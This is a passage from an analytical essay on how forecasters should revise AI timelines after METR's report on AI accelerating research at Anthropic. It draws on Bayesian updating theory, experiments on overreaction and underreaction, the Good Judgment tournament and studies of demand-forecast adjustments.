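Doubling experimental compute multiplies software progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Tadepalli estimates a smaller effect on overall capability, a factor of 1.24, because capability also depends on training compute. He concludes that after allowing for the extra experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

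The argument is an inference from what would be sensible for Anthropic to do. METR saw internal data on compute, which may bear on the question, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. But the objection makes a large difference to the AI Futures Project's starting figure. The following table shows the acceleration due to AI for two of METR's estimates of the overall speed-up and two possible values for AI's share of the extra pace.

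| Overall speed-up | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |

The lower speed-up and the lower share give a result of 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected before the report. For a forecaster who finds those inputs more plausible, the report is no great surprise and gives little reason to follow the revision.

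Tadepalli also doubted that AI was helping individual researchers enough for the attribution to AI to be right. Cotra had calculated that for better software to double the overall pace of progress, software progress must speed up by a factor of more than two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Researchers have to test ideas as well as think of them, so if labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software factor. A rough software range of 2 to 3 gives 4 to 9 for labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required labour speed-up to perhaps 10. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 in their own work.

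Those reports came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. To show how implausible such numbers are, Tadepalli considered a speed-up of 7, which he had earlier calculated would be enough to explain an overall acceleration of about 1.6. By the formula above, working seven times faster multiplies software progress by about 2.9, and losing 91% of experimental compute would cancel that gain. If so, Anthropic should prefer losing up to 91% of its experimental compute, or by a similar calculation up to 98% of its researchers, to giving up its best AI models. Tadepalli suspected that few of its researchers would agree.

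OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculated that this implies AI sped up labour by a factor of about 1.3, and overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. The question left out the help the older model already gave, and it concerned a different company. Tadepalli thought the true figure was higher, though not by much. Still, asking people what they would give up is probably a better test than asking for a multiple. As he points out, people who readily say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive.

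A forecaster could reject both objections and still not adopt the group's forecast for TED-AI. Sceptics of short timelines mostly dispute the step from automated research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. They expect this step to be slow because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. Mowshowitz assumes that an automated researcher would quickly build something much more general.

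METR's report does not settle the matter, so a forecaster's earlier opinion of that step should carry over largely unchanged. Suppose someone now gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it does, gives TED-AI a 30% chance of following before the year ends. Their probability of TED-AI before 2028 should be 18%, about half the lowest figure from the AI Futures Project. This forecast is consistent with everything METR found.

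Many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting Google DeepMind among the leaders because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead by using their better internal models to speed up research. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. If AI help now largely determines who advances fastest, a company with weaker internal models should not have been able to catch up. Google's own figures on research automation also looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind in its unreleased models. Catching up in public models is therefore only moderate evidence, and it is more relevant to whether the leader can pull away than to how fast the whole industry is moving.

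His last complaint was that people's updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had posted that METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Onlookers can check themselves for the same asymmetry. Anyone who shortened their timeline because of METR's report should be willing to lengthen it somewhat because of OpenAI's survey or DeepMind's return. If they update only on alarming evidence, their forecast will drift towards earlier dates even when the evidence as a whole is balanced.

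More evidence on both sides appeared that month. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used METR's evaluations of public models to describe abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The next day, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. The gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October. These gaps fit METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. A model can improve twice as fast on problems with clear answers and still lag on ordinary research, where much of the difficulty is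 deciding what to do.

### What was already public

Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but thought they should not have changed many minds. He said he had made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He asked those who had not, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?"

He could point to much earlier evidence. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Another system card had implied about 1.7 on the index that METR used, so METR's 1.9 was a modest increase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, included figures on how much of the company's AI research AI was doing. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude, Anthropic's AI, would lead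 internal research by mid-2027 and that this research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues got a similar date from one of their methods. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic had also told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which includes progress at twice the earlier rate.

This is good evidence that attentive readers could have revised their timelines earlier, but weaker evidence that those who waited were wrong to. The September figures and the system cards came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see its progress, whereas METR had no payment at stake and had seen the underlying records. METR's broad agreement with Anthropic added little for readers who already believed the company, but it was new and useful evidence for those who doubted it.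 METR's own staff, who follow such matters closely, had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the conclusion was less obvious than Mowshowitz suggests.

His own forecast shows that people who see the evidence early don't always predict the earliest date. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than any of the AI Futures Project's authors did. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility.

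### Judging the evidence without the name

When a prominent researcher revises a timeline, a forecaster can ask what the researcher saw that the forecaster had not, and whether others can inspect it. The forecaster can then imagine getting the same material from a stranger and estimate how much it would have changed their forecast. Any change beyond that comes from the researcher's reputation and needs separate justification.

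For someone who had already adjusted their forecast to METR's report, the AI Futures Project's update added only the conversion to 1.7, the extrapolations and the filtered model. Anyone can check and dispute these, as Tadepalli did. They amount to an argument that SAR is likely in 2027 if AI's share of the acceleration is about 80% and recent trends continue. A reader who doubts either condition should adjust their forecast only a little, but one who accepts both and had never worked out what follows from them might reasonably adjust it a lot, even if the post were anonymous.

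People usually learn of the evidence and the famous name together. As a precaution, forecasters can read the main source and write down a new probability before looking at the expert's number. For the November update, that meant reading METR's report, or at least the public estimates, before the forecasts for 2027.

The exercise is harder with Christiano, whose November figures came a few days later. As an OpenAI board member, he may have seen evidence that the public has not, but forecasters can't tell from a probability alone how much it depends on that evidence. With a revision like his, they have to judge the researcher's reliability as well as the argument.

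### When testimony is the only access

METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speed-up is testimony, because METR's staff based it on evidence they saw and readers cannot repeat the process. The British House of Commons committee that oversees business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

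Anthropic's agreement gives some assurance that METR did not misread the data, but both describe the same records, so the agreement is not a second measurement.

An evaluator with access to a company's confidential evidence can improve on the company's public statements even without publishing that evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from August 2026. Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed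 that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but anyone relying on it would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

Testimony can't have a high likelihood ratio if the witness would often have said the same thing were it false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that METR would have credited AI with most of the acceleration whether or not that was true, perhaps because the staff it interviewed overrated their AI tools. The report could then be at most five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (100% against 20%), however conclusive the hidden evidence is. More realistically, the evidence is not conclusive and the ratio is lower. Suppose that in the other 80% of cases METR would have reached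 this conclusion 90% of the time if the claim was true and 9% of the time if it was false. The evidence itself would have a likelihood ratio of 10, but METR's report would have a ratio of about 3.4.

Some features of METR's report make the 20% look too high. Its team had not expected the result, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of which important items it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on trust. Mowshowitz inferred that the evidence METR could not publish makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be true, but METR did not claim that this evidence was decisive. It wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

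When an employee hints at alarming internal results and gives an earlier date, forecasters have much less to evaluate. They don't know what the employee saw, what other explanations the employee considered, or whether the employee would have spoken up after a disappointing month. Unless they have reason to think the employee would have kept quiet or given a later date in that case, the likelihood ratio should stay close to 1.

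Some private evidence can be checked later, when companies release the models behind it. Part of METR's case for acceleration came from the scores of internal models that outsiders could not use. If Anthropic really is progressing about twice as fast as before, the models it releases over the following months should score on or near the steeper trend line. A forecaster who updated partly because they trusted METR's account can record the expected scores now and reverse some of the update if the released models fall short.

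## When a large change of forecast is rational

If a researcher gives a milestone a 20% probability in August and 60% in November, both figures can be right for the evidence available at the time, even though the change can look careless. Probability theory limits how a rational forecaster's probabilities can move, but the limits apply to averages over many possible moves and seldom rule out a single one.

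### The expected-change rule

A rational forecaster, in the Bayesian sense used here, holds consistent probabilities and updates them by the right likelihood ratio. Their probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold at any given later date, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 20% chance, but expects on average to give it 30% after the next round of model releases, should therefore say 30% now.

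The rule fixes the average of the possible changes but not their size. Suppose the forecaster at 20% is waiting for a report on automated AI research and thinks there is a 10% chance that the results will be alarming. Alarming results would raise the forecast to 65%, and any others would lower it to 15%. The average is 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%, or 20%, as the rule requires. The forecast will probably fall by 5 percentage points, but a rise of 45 points would be just as rational if the results were alarming.

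Large jumps do have to be rare. A forecaster who starts at 20% should reach 80% at most one time in four. If they reached 80% more often, and were right 80% of the time when they did, the milestone would arrive in more than 20% of cases, so the starting forecast would have been too low. By the same reasoning, they should reach 60% at most one time in three.

The rule is about what forecasters can expect of their own forecasts. Someone who has read more can often predict which way they will revise, as Mowshowitz could with people who had not yet absorbed Anthropic's figures. The rule also applies only to probabilities, not to median dates, which move predictably later if the yearly chance stays the same and the milestone is not reached.

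### Why forecasts drift in one direction

Questions with a deadline produce long runs of small changes in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving within two years, with the same chance each month if it has not arrived already. If nothing happens, the forecast should be 10.6% with a year left, 5.4% with six months left and 0.9% with one month left. Four times out of five, the forecast will only fall over the two years. In the remaining case, it will jump to 100% when the milestone arrives.

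Cutting the forecast straight to 5% in anticipation of this trend would be a mistake, because the event happens 20% of the time. The small cuts are right only because each month without the milestone gives the forecaster a little new evidence.

AI milestones usually come with some warning, so a real forecast would probably jump before the event and by less. Its moves would still be lopsided, and this isn't limited to forecasts with deadlines. Anyone who gives a claim a 20% chance thinks it is probably false, so they should expect most future evidence to count against it. Their forecast might have a four in five chance of falling to 17% and a one in five chance of rising to 32%, which again averages 20%. It is therefore quite normal for a rational forecaster who started below 50% to make a long series of small moves towards "no", interrupted by one abrupt move towards "yes".

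Such drift can also come from sluggishness, when a forecaster sees where the evidence points but moves only part of the way each time. Sluggish forecasters drift more than rational ones, so drift is weak evidence of sluggishness. Calibration across many resolved questions is a better check. If a forecaster's first probabilities are well calibrated but their later ones are increasingly too cautious, they are updating too slowly.

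For the same reason, a researcher deserves little credit merely because others keep moving towards their view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, a bolder forecaster gives each 99%, and nine happen. On those nine, the crowd ends up moving towards the bolder forecaster, who seems to have been right early. But the bolder forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the larger penalty for the one miss outweighs the small advantage on the other nine.

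### How much movement is too much

A forecaster's whole series of probabilities might show that something is wrong, even if single jumps and long drifts can both be rational. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test that can be applied without judging what the right probabilities were. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in probability, with uncertainty reduction, which is how far p(1 − p) falls between the first forecast and the last. This measure of uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average.

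The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster moves from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By the expected-change rule, the average of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a series of any length. If the series runs until the outcome is known, no uncertainty is left at the end, so the expected movement over the whole series equals the uncertainty at the start.

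Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a forecast of the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. A tail on the first toss takes it to 0%, a movement of 1/16. A head takes it to 50%, and the second toss then takes it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. The two first-toss results are equally likely, so the average movement is also 3/16.

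A researcher might put the probability of a milestone at 20%, then 60%, then 30%, then 70%. The changes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, and the sum of their squares, the movement, is 0.41. For a Bayesian who starts at 20%, the expected movement is 0.16 by the time the outcome is known, and no more than that at any earlier date. This researcher has moved more than two and a half times as much and, at 70%, is still nearly as uncertain as possible.

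One series proves little, even when its movement looks this damning. The theorem allows a Bayesian starting at 20% to produce movement of 0.41 or more up to 39% of the time. Movement can't be negative, so if this happened more often, those cases alone would push the average above 0.16. Under Augenblick and Rabin's tighter limit, rejecting the idea that the researcher is Bayesian at the usual 5% level requires movement of about 2.2, or fourteen swings of 40 points. They suspect that the true threshold is lower, but even so, nobody makes that many public revisions about one milestone.

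Calculating the chance of this particular zigzag instead would overstate the evidence of irrationality, because the critic would be choosing the pattern after seeing it. A Bayesian at 20% rises to 60% at most a third of the time, falls from 60% to 30% at most 57% of the time, and climbs from 30% to 70% at most 43% of the time, so the whole sequence has at most about an 8% chance. But with dozens of researchers giving interviews, a few perfectly rational ones will have records like this, and people will remember those.

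Judging whether a forecaster revises too much requires many resolved questions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main statistical test only if either total movement or total starting uncertainty is at least 3. For forecasts that start at 20%, this means about 19 resolved questions, far more than most AI researchers have answered in public. The test is informative where such data exist. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement among thousands of geopolitical forecasters.

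Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or neglect their starting probability, and too little suggests that they underreact or cling to it. But one series with little movement isn't enough to show that a forecaster is stubborn. In the deadline example above, the forecaster's movement is below 0.002 whenever the milestone fails to arrive, which happens in four cases out of five.

Researchers usually state their forecasts only occasionally. This doesn't distort the test, because someone who announces a forecast once a year looks like someone who receives a year's evidence at once. An abrupt public revision may be the sum of a year of small private updates. Careless wording does distort the test, because random error always adds movement. Christiano's two estimates for 2040 suggest that a researcher can give different figures on different days with no new evidence. If the figures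 are 40% and 60%, that change alone adds 0.04, a quarter of all the movement expected from a forecast that starts at 20%.

The test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be highly probable for some Bayesian unless the spread of possible outcomes is known. A median that moves from 2027 to 2034 and back might be a large change for one researcher but a modest one for another whose interval runs to the 2080s. An observer has to obtain or estimate the probability for a fixed date before applying the test.

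### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. People generally know whether a piece of news should raise or lower a probability, but they have only a rough idea of how much. They therefore treat it as closer to average strength than it is, so they react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

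Their first experiment had 500 participants and two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits so that the card ranged from almost worthless as evidence to nearly conclusive. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Overreaction changed to underreaction where the card indicated the right deck 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had hardly tested evidence weaker than this.

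Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. Applying it to a forecaster who starts at 20% gives the following results.

| True likelihood ratio | Treated on average as | Correct new forecast | Typical new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 22% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 1.27 | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 43% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71% | 57% |

Overreacting to a single piece of weak evidence adds a point or so of error, while underreacting to a single piece of strong evidence can add 14. Small overreactions become serious when they accumulate, as when a forecaster moves a little too far after every interview and podcast.

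A second group of 500 gave similar results when the decks were not equally likely. The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. Fans gave first-quarter shots, which change that chance only slightly, about 1.6 times the proper weight. They gave fourth-quarter shots, which matter much more, less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

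Betting and options markets show the same pattern. The researchers applied the movement test to over 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about twenty years of options on the S&P 500 stock index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news contained little information. Near the end of the events, sports betting prices generally moved too little. In the options market, the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks before expiry.

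The effect was weaker in participants who had more practice, did better on a test of reflective thinking or felt surer of their answers. It could be stronger for AI timelines, where nobody knows the likelihood ratios and practice brings little feedback. But the theory assumes that people know which way the evidence points, and when they don't, they tend to react too little. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* also presents a model in which people who overlook several features of the evidence at once may not follow the pattern.

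Whether people overreact or underreact to new information also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when they had to infer the underlying state of affairs and overreacted when they had to forecast an outcome. Bastianello and Imas (2025) report in their slides, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, that overreaction in surveys of economic forecasts is more common at longer horizons. If these findings carry over to AI, someone who reads a report like METR's could be too slow to accept that progress has sped up, yet shift their date for superintelligence too far.

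People also fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together make a strong case for it, as Piccione and Rubinstein show in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, and two independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 5. Either finding alone raises the forecast to 9%, but both together raise it to 34%. People may miss this because the event still seems remote after either finding alone. A researcher who jumps from 2% to 34% may have combined the evidence correctly, provided that the two findings really are independent.

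### Has the process itself changed?

Many abrupt revisions to AI timelines rest on a claim that progress has entered a new phase, not just that it was a little faster this quarter. Statisticians call this a regime shift, a change in the process that generates the data. How much to change a forecast then depends on how often such shifts occur and how clearly the data distinguish the new regime from the old.

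Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested whether people take these facts into account. Participants watched balls drawn from a mostly red urn, knowing that the experimenters' program might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from about 2% to 20%, and the share of balls in the urn's main colour ranged from 60% to 90%. Participants could see these numbers throughout, but they reacted mainly to the colours drawn. Compared with a Bayesian, they were most prone to overreact when switches were rare and the two urns had similar mixes, and to underreact when switches were common and the mixes were very different.

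In the simplest version, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisy condition, they did so when the true probability of a switch averaged only 11%. In the most unstable and clear condition, they waited until it was 90%.

The pattern is relative, and people can underreact even in stable settings. When 40 other students had to state probabilities, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. After a blue ball in the most unstable condition with the clearest signals, the correct rise was typically 23 points, and students raised their estimates by 12. In the most stable and noisy condition, the correct rise was 6 points, and students raised their estimates by 2. Random error can't fully explain the pattern, because it remained in a third experiment that matched the sequences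 to make the correct answers nearly equal across conditions.

Practice helps only sometimes. Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found in *Learning to detect change* that participants improved considerably in some of 12 such environments and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. AI forecasters may wait years to learn whether a supposed shift was real.

The base rate of shifts can matter more than a new report of one. The next table gives the probability that a shift has occurred in the past year, given such a report. The rows differ in how often shifts usually happen, and the columns in how informative the report is.

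| Usual chance of a shift in a year | Noisy report (likelihood ratio 4) | Clear report (likelihood ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 40% | 73% | 93% |

Two forecasters who read the same noisy report could rationally end up with forecasts of 17% and 73%. They would be disagreeing about the history of AI, so rereading the report would not resolve their disagreement.

To find the right row, forecasters would need a long series of scores on a measure chosen in advance, so they could count how often the slope changed and see whether each new slope lasted. To find the right column, they would check whether other measures changed at the same time and how many of the shifts people announced in real time were false alarms.

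There is a good case that AI progress is unstable. It appears to have shifted twice in about two years, first with the speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 and then with Anthropic's acceleration from late 2025. New training methods could cause more shifts, and AI that does research could cause a large one. On this view, people who wait for conclusive proof are making the same mistake as the students who held out until 90%.

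The opposing view is that these shifts are not really separate. If both came from training models to reason, they may be a single gain that reached two companies at different times, and many such gains can add up to a steady trend over a decade. The evidence is also noisy, as the wide range of estimates from METR's data shows. On this view, forecasters typically err by treating a few months of fast progress as a lasting change in the trend.

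The record is too short to be conclusive, but it contains better evidence that shifts are frequent than that signals are clear. This puts AI nearest the lower left of the table, where a substantial update is reasonable but near-certainty is not. Massey and Wu's results give no firm prediction about whether people will overreact or underreact under this mix of conditions.

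## What forecasting studies show about small and large updates

A large revision can be rational, but people who make large revisions could still usually be poor forecasters. Probably the largest study of the subject seems to suggest that they are. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year tournament changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. But most of the link between small updates and accuracy comes from people's initial forecasts, so the study doesn't show that onlookers should distrust every abrupt revision to an AI timeline.

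### How the tournament measured updating

From 2011 to 2015, research teams competed to forecast world events for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and let them change their probabilities at any time. Atanasov and colleagues analysed 481 of its questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. Their main sample was 515 forecasters who worked alone and had updated on at least ten questions.

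The researchers recorded how often each forecaster updated, how large the updates were, and how often the forecaster re-entered the same number. In their example, a forecaster is asked whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. The forecaster answers 25%, enters 25% again, and later moves to 45% and then to 9%. The update frequency is 3, which includes the first forecast but not the repeated one. The update magnitude is 28 percentage points, the average of a 20-point rise and a 36-point fall. One of the four entries is a confirmation, meaning that it repeats the previous number.

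Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured these updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. Measuring both on the same questions would be misleading. For example, if nothing happens in Syria, anyone who started at 5% and stayed near it will have both small updates and an excellent score, perhaps through luck.

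The average forecaster made 2.0 forecasts per question, a first one and one update, and the average update was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the title the project gave to the top 2% each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question, and their average update was 11 percentage points. By then they had also received training and worked in teams, so the difference is not entirely due to individual skill.

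The next table splits the main sample at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and the median magnitude (19 points). Brier scores here range from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, so a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Higher discrimination scores are better.

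| Updates | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

The best and worst groups differ by 0.14, with about 0.12 of that coming from discrimination and only 0.02 from calibration. The small, frequent updaters were much better at telling which events would happen, as well as more cautious with their probabilities.

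Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who made larger updates on one half of the questions tended to have worse Brier scores on the other half (a correlation of 0.45). Past accuracy predicted those scores much better, with a correlation of 0.75, and controlling for it reduced the estimated effect of update size by three-quarters. The size of someone's updates is therefore useful mainly when they have no track record to check.

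People who often re-entered their previous forecast did slightly worse than others, and this habit was almost uncorrelated with making small updates.

### What a large update counts against

To find out where the advantage of small updaters came from, Atanasov and colleagues scored people's first and last forecasts separately. Forecasters whose updates were one standard deviation smaller than average made first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations better. The advantage was only 0.04 for last forecasts, and it disappeared in the final third of the time a question was open. Frequent updating showed the opposite pattern, with no link to the accuracy of first forecasts and a strong link to the accuracy of last forecasts.

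A little algebra shows why small updates go with good first forecasts. Suppose someone moves from p to q, and q is well calibrated. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the expected Brier score of the old forecast is then worse than that of the new one by:

(p − q)²

An 11-point update implies that the old forecast was worse than the new one by 0.012, and a 40-point update implies 0.16. The formula assumes that the new forecast is sound, so it can't test whether it is. It also doesn't show that the old forecast was unreasonable when it was made, since important news may have arrived in between. But the tournament's forecasters answered the same questions over the same months, and those who needed large corrections on question after question had usually made poor initial forecasts.

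A large revision is therefore stronger evidence against the researcher's earlier forecast than against the new one. If a researcher moves from 20% to 60%, the 20% is more doubtful. The 60% is also somewhat doubtful, because small updaters' last forecasts were still better by 0.04 when compared with those of large updaters who updated equally often. The gap was wider without adjusting for update frequency. In one comparison, small updaters' forecasts scored an average of 0.22 and large updaters' 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better.

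Atanasov and colleagues also simulated the effect of making everyone's updates smaller or larger. In the Assad example, updates 30% smaller would have taken the forecaster from 25% to 39% and then to about 14%, instead of 9%. Updates 30% larger would have ended at about 4%. They scored only the last forecast on each question. Shrinking everyone's updates made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones.

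A common compromise for an onlooker who doesn't quite trust a revision is to pick a number between the researcher's old and new forecasts. Shrinking all of a person's updates by 30% produces such a number, equal to 70% of the last forecast plus 30% of the first. For the researcher who moved from 20% to 60%, it gives 48%. In the tournament, this sort of blending made forecasts worse on average. A doubtful onlooker would do better to blend the new forecast with something independent of the researcher, such as the onlooker's own estimate or a base rate.

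Noisy first forecasts would produce excess movement on their own, because people have to correct them later. This may explain why the movement test, by which large updaters moved too much, seems to conflict with the simulation.

### Why advice to make small updates could backfire

The project randomly assigned about half of its volunteers to roughly an hour of training on starting from base rates, combining several sources and updating on new information. Accuracy improved by about 8% to 10% over each season. Trained forecasters' updates were also 12% smaller, averaging 0.19 against 0.22 for the untrained.

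Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. They explicitly warn against taking this as a reason to tell forecasters to make smaller updates. The training never included such advice, and the simulation shows that mechanically shrinking updates would have done harm.

Their estimate is also weaker evidence of cause than it looks, because the project randomised the training but not the size of anyone's updates. If learning about base rates gave people better first forecasts, they would have had less to correct later, so their updates would have been smaller. Atanasov and colleagues consider this explanation, and it fits their finding that small updaters gained most of their advantage at the start. They found less support for the idea that small updaters read more, since those forecasters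 were no more likely to click on the news links the project provided.

A forecaster who keeps having to make large changes to an AI timeline should therefore look for the error in the starting estimate, which may have relied on one trend or given too little probability to fast progress. Making smaller changes next time would not correct that error.

### When large adjustments do better than small ones

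The opposite seems to hold in business forecasting. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software produced a demand forecast for each product, which staff could then adjust for events such as a sales promotion. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it.

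The four companies were a retailer and three manufacturers, of medicines, food and cleaning products. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that adjustments at the manufacturers lowered the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the four-company study, divides the adjustments at each company's median size and gives the share that were in the right direction.

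| Adjustment | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that staff make a large adjustment only when they have a good reason, because managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small adjustments were tweaks that showed people were doing their jobs. Something similar may apply to AI researchers. Someone who publicly moves a date by ten years invites more scrutiny than someone who moves it by one, and may have checked the reasons more carefully.

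Later evidence weakens this explanation. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did well, but staff showed little sign of making good use of relevant information the software lacked, and seemed to respond to irrelevant or weak cues. The size of the gains is also uncertain. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) argues that percentage errors are generally unsuitable for this kind of data, partly because many products sell in small numbers. The figures on direction avoid this problem because they don't depend on the size of the error.

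Even forecasters who adjusted in the right direction could go too far. About two-thirds of the manufacturers' upward adjustments left the forecast too high, either because demand rose less than they expected or because it didn't rise at all. This bias tended to grow with the size of the adjustment. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. It's hard to say which direction would be optimistic for AI timelines, since an early date may please an investor but frighten a safety researcher. But an observer can accept that a researcher had good reason to shorten a timeline and still doubt that the reason justified the full revision.

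The retailer's staff appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%, when they adjusted forecasts upward. But they were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock, and everyone called that estimate a forecast. Anyone who scores a researcher's cautious planning date as if it were a median makes the same mistake.

The tournament and the companies differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Tournament forecasters competed on accuracy and revised their own forecasts, so they knew the reasoning behind the numbers. Company staff revised a program's forecasts and had reasons to look busy. Augenblick and colleagues found in their experiments that people tend to overreact to weak evidence. That could also explain why small adjustments made forecasts less accurate, but not why large upward adjustments overshot.

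For weighing a revision, the most important difference between the studies is that Atanasov and colleagues compared people, while Fildes and his co-authors compared individual changes to forecasts. The first team found that people who habitually made large updates were less accurate, and the second found that large changes were more often justified than small ones. Both findings can be true, because a careful forecaster may make small updates nearly all the time and a large one when something important happens.

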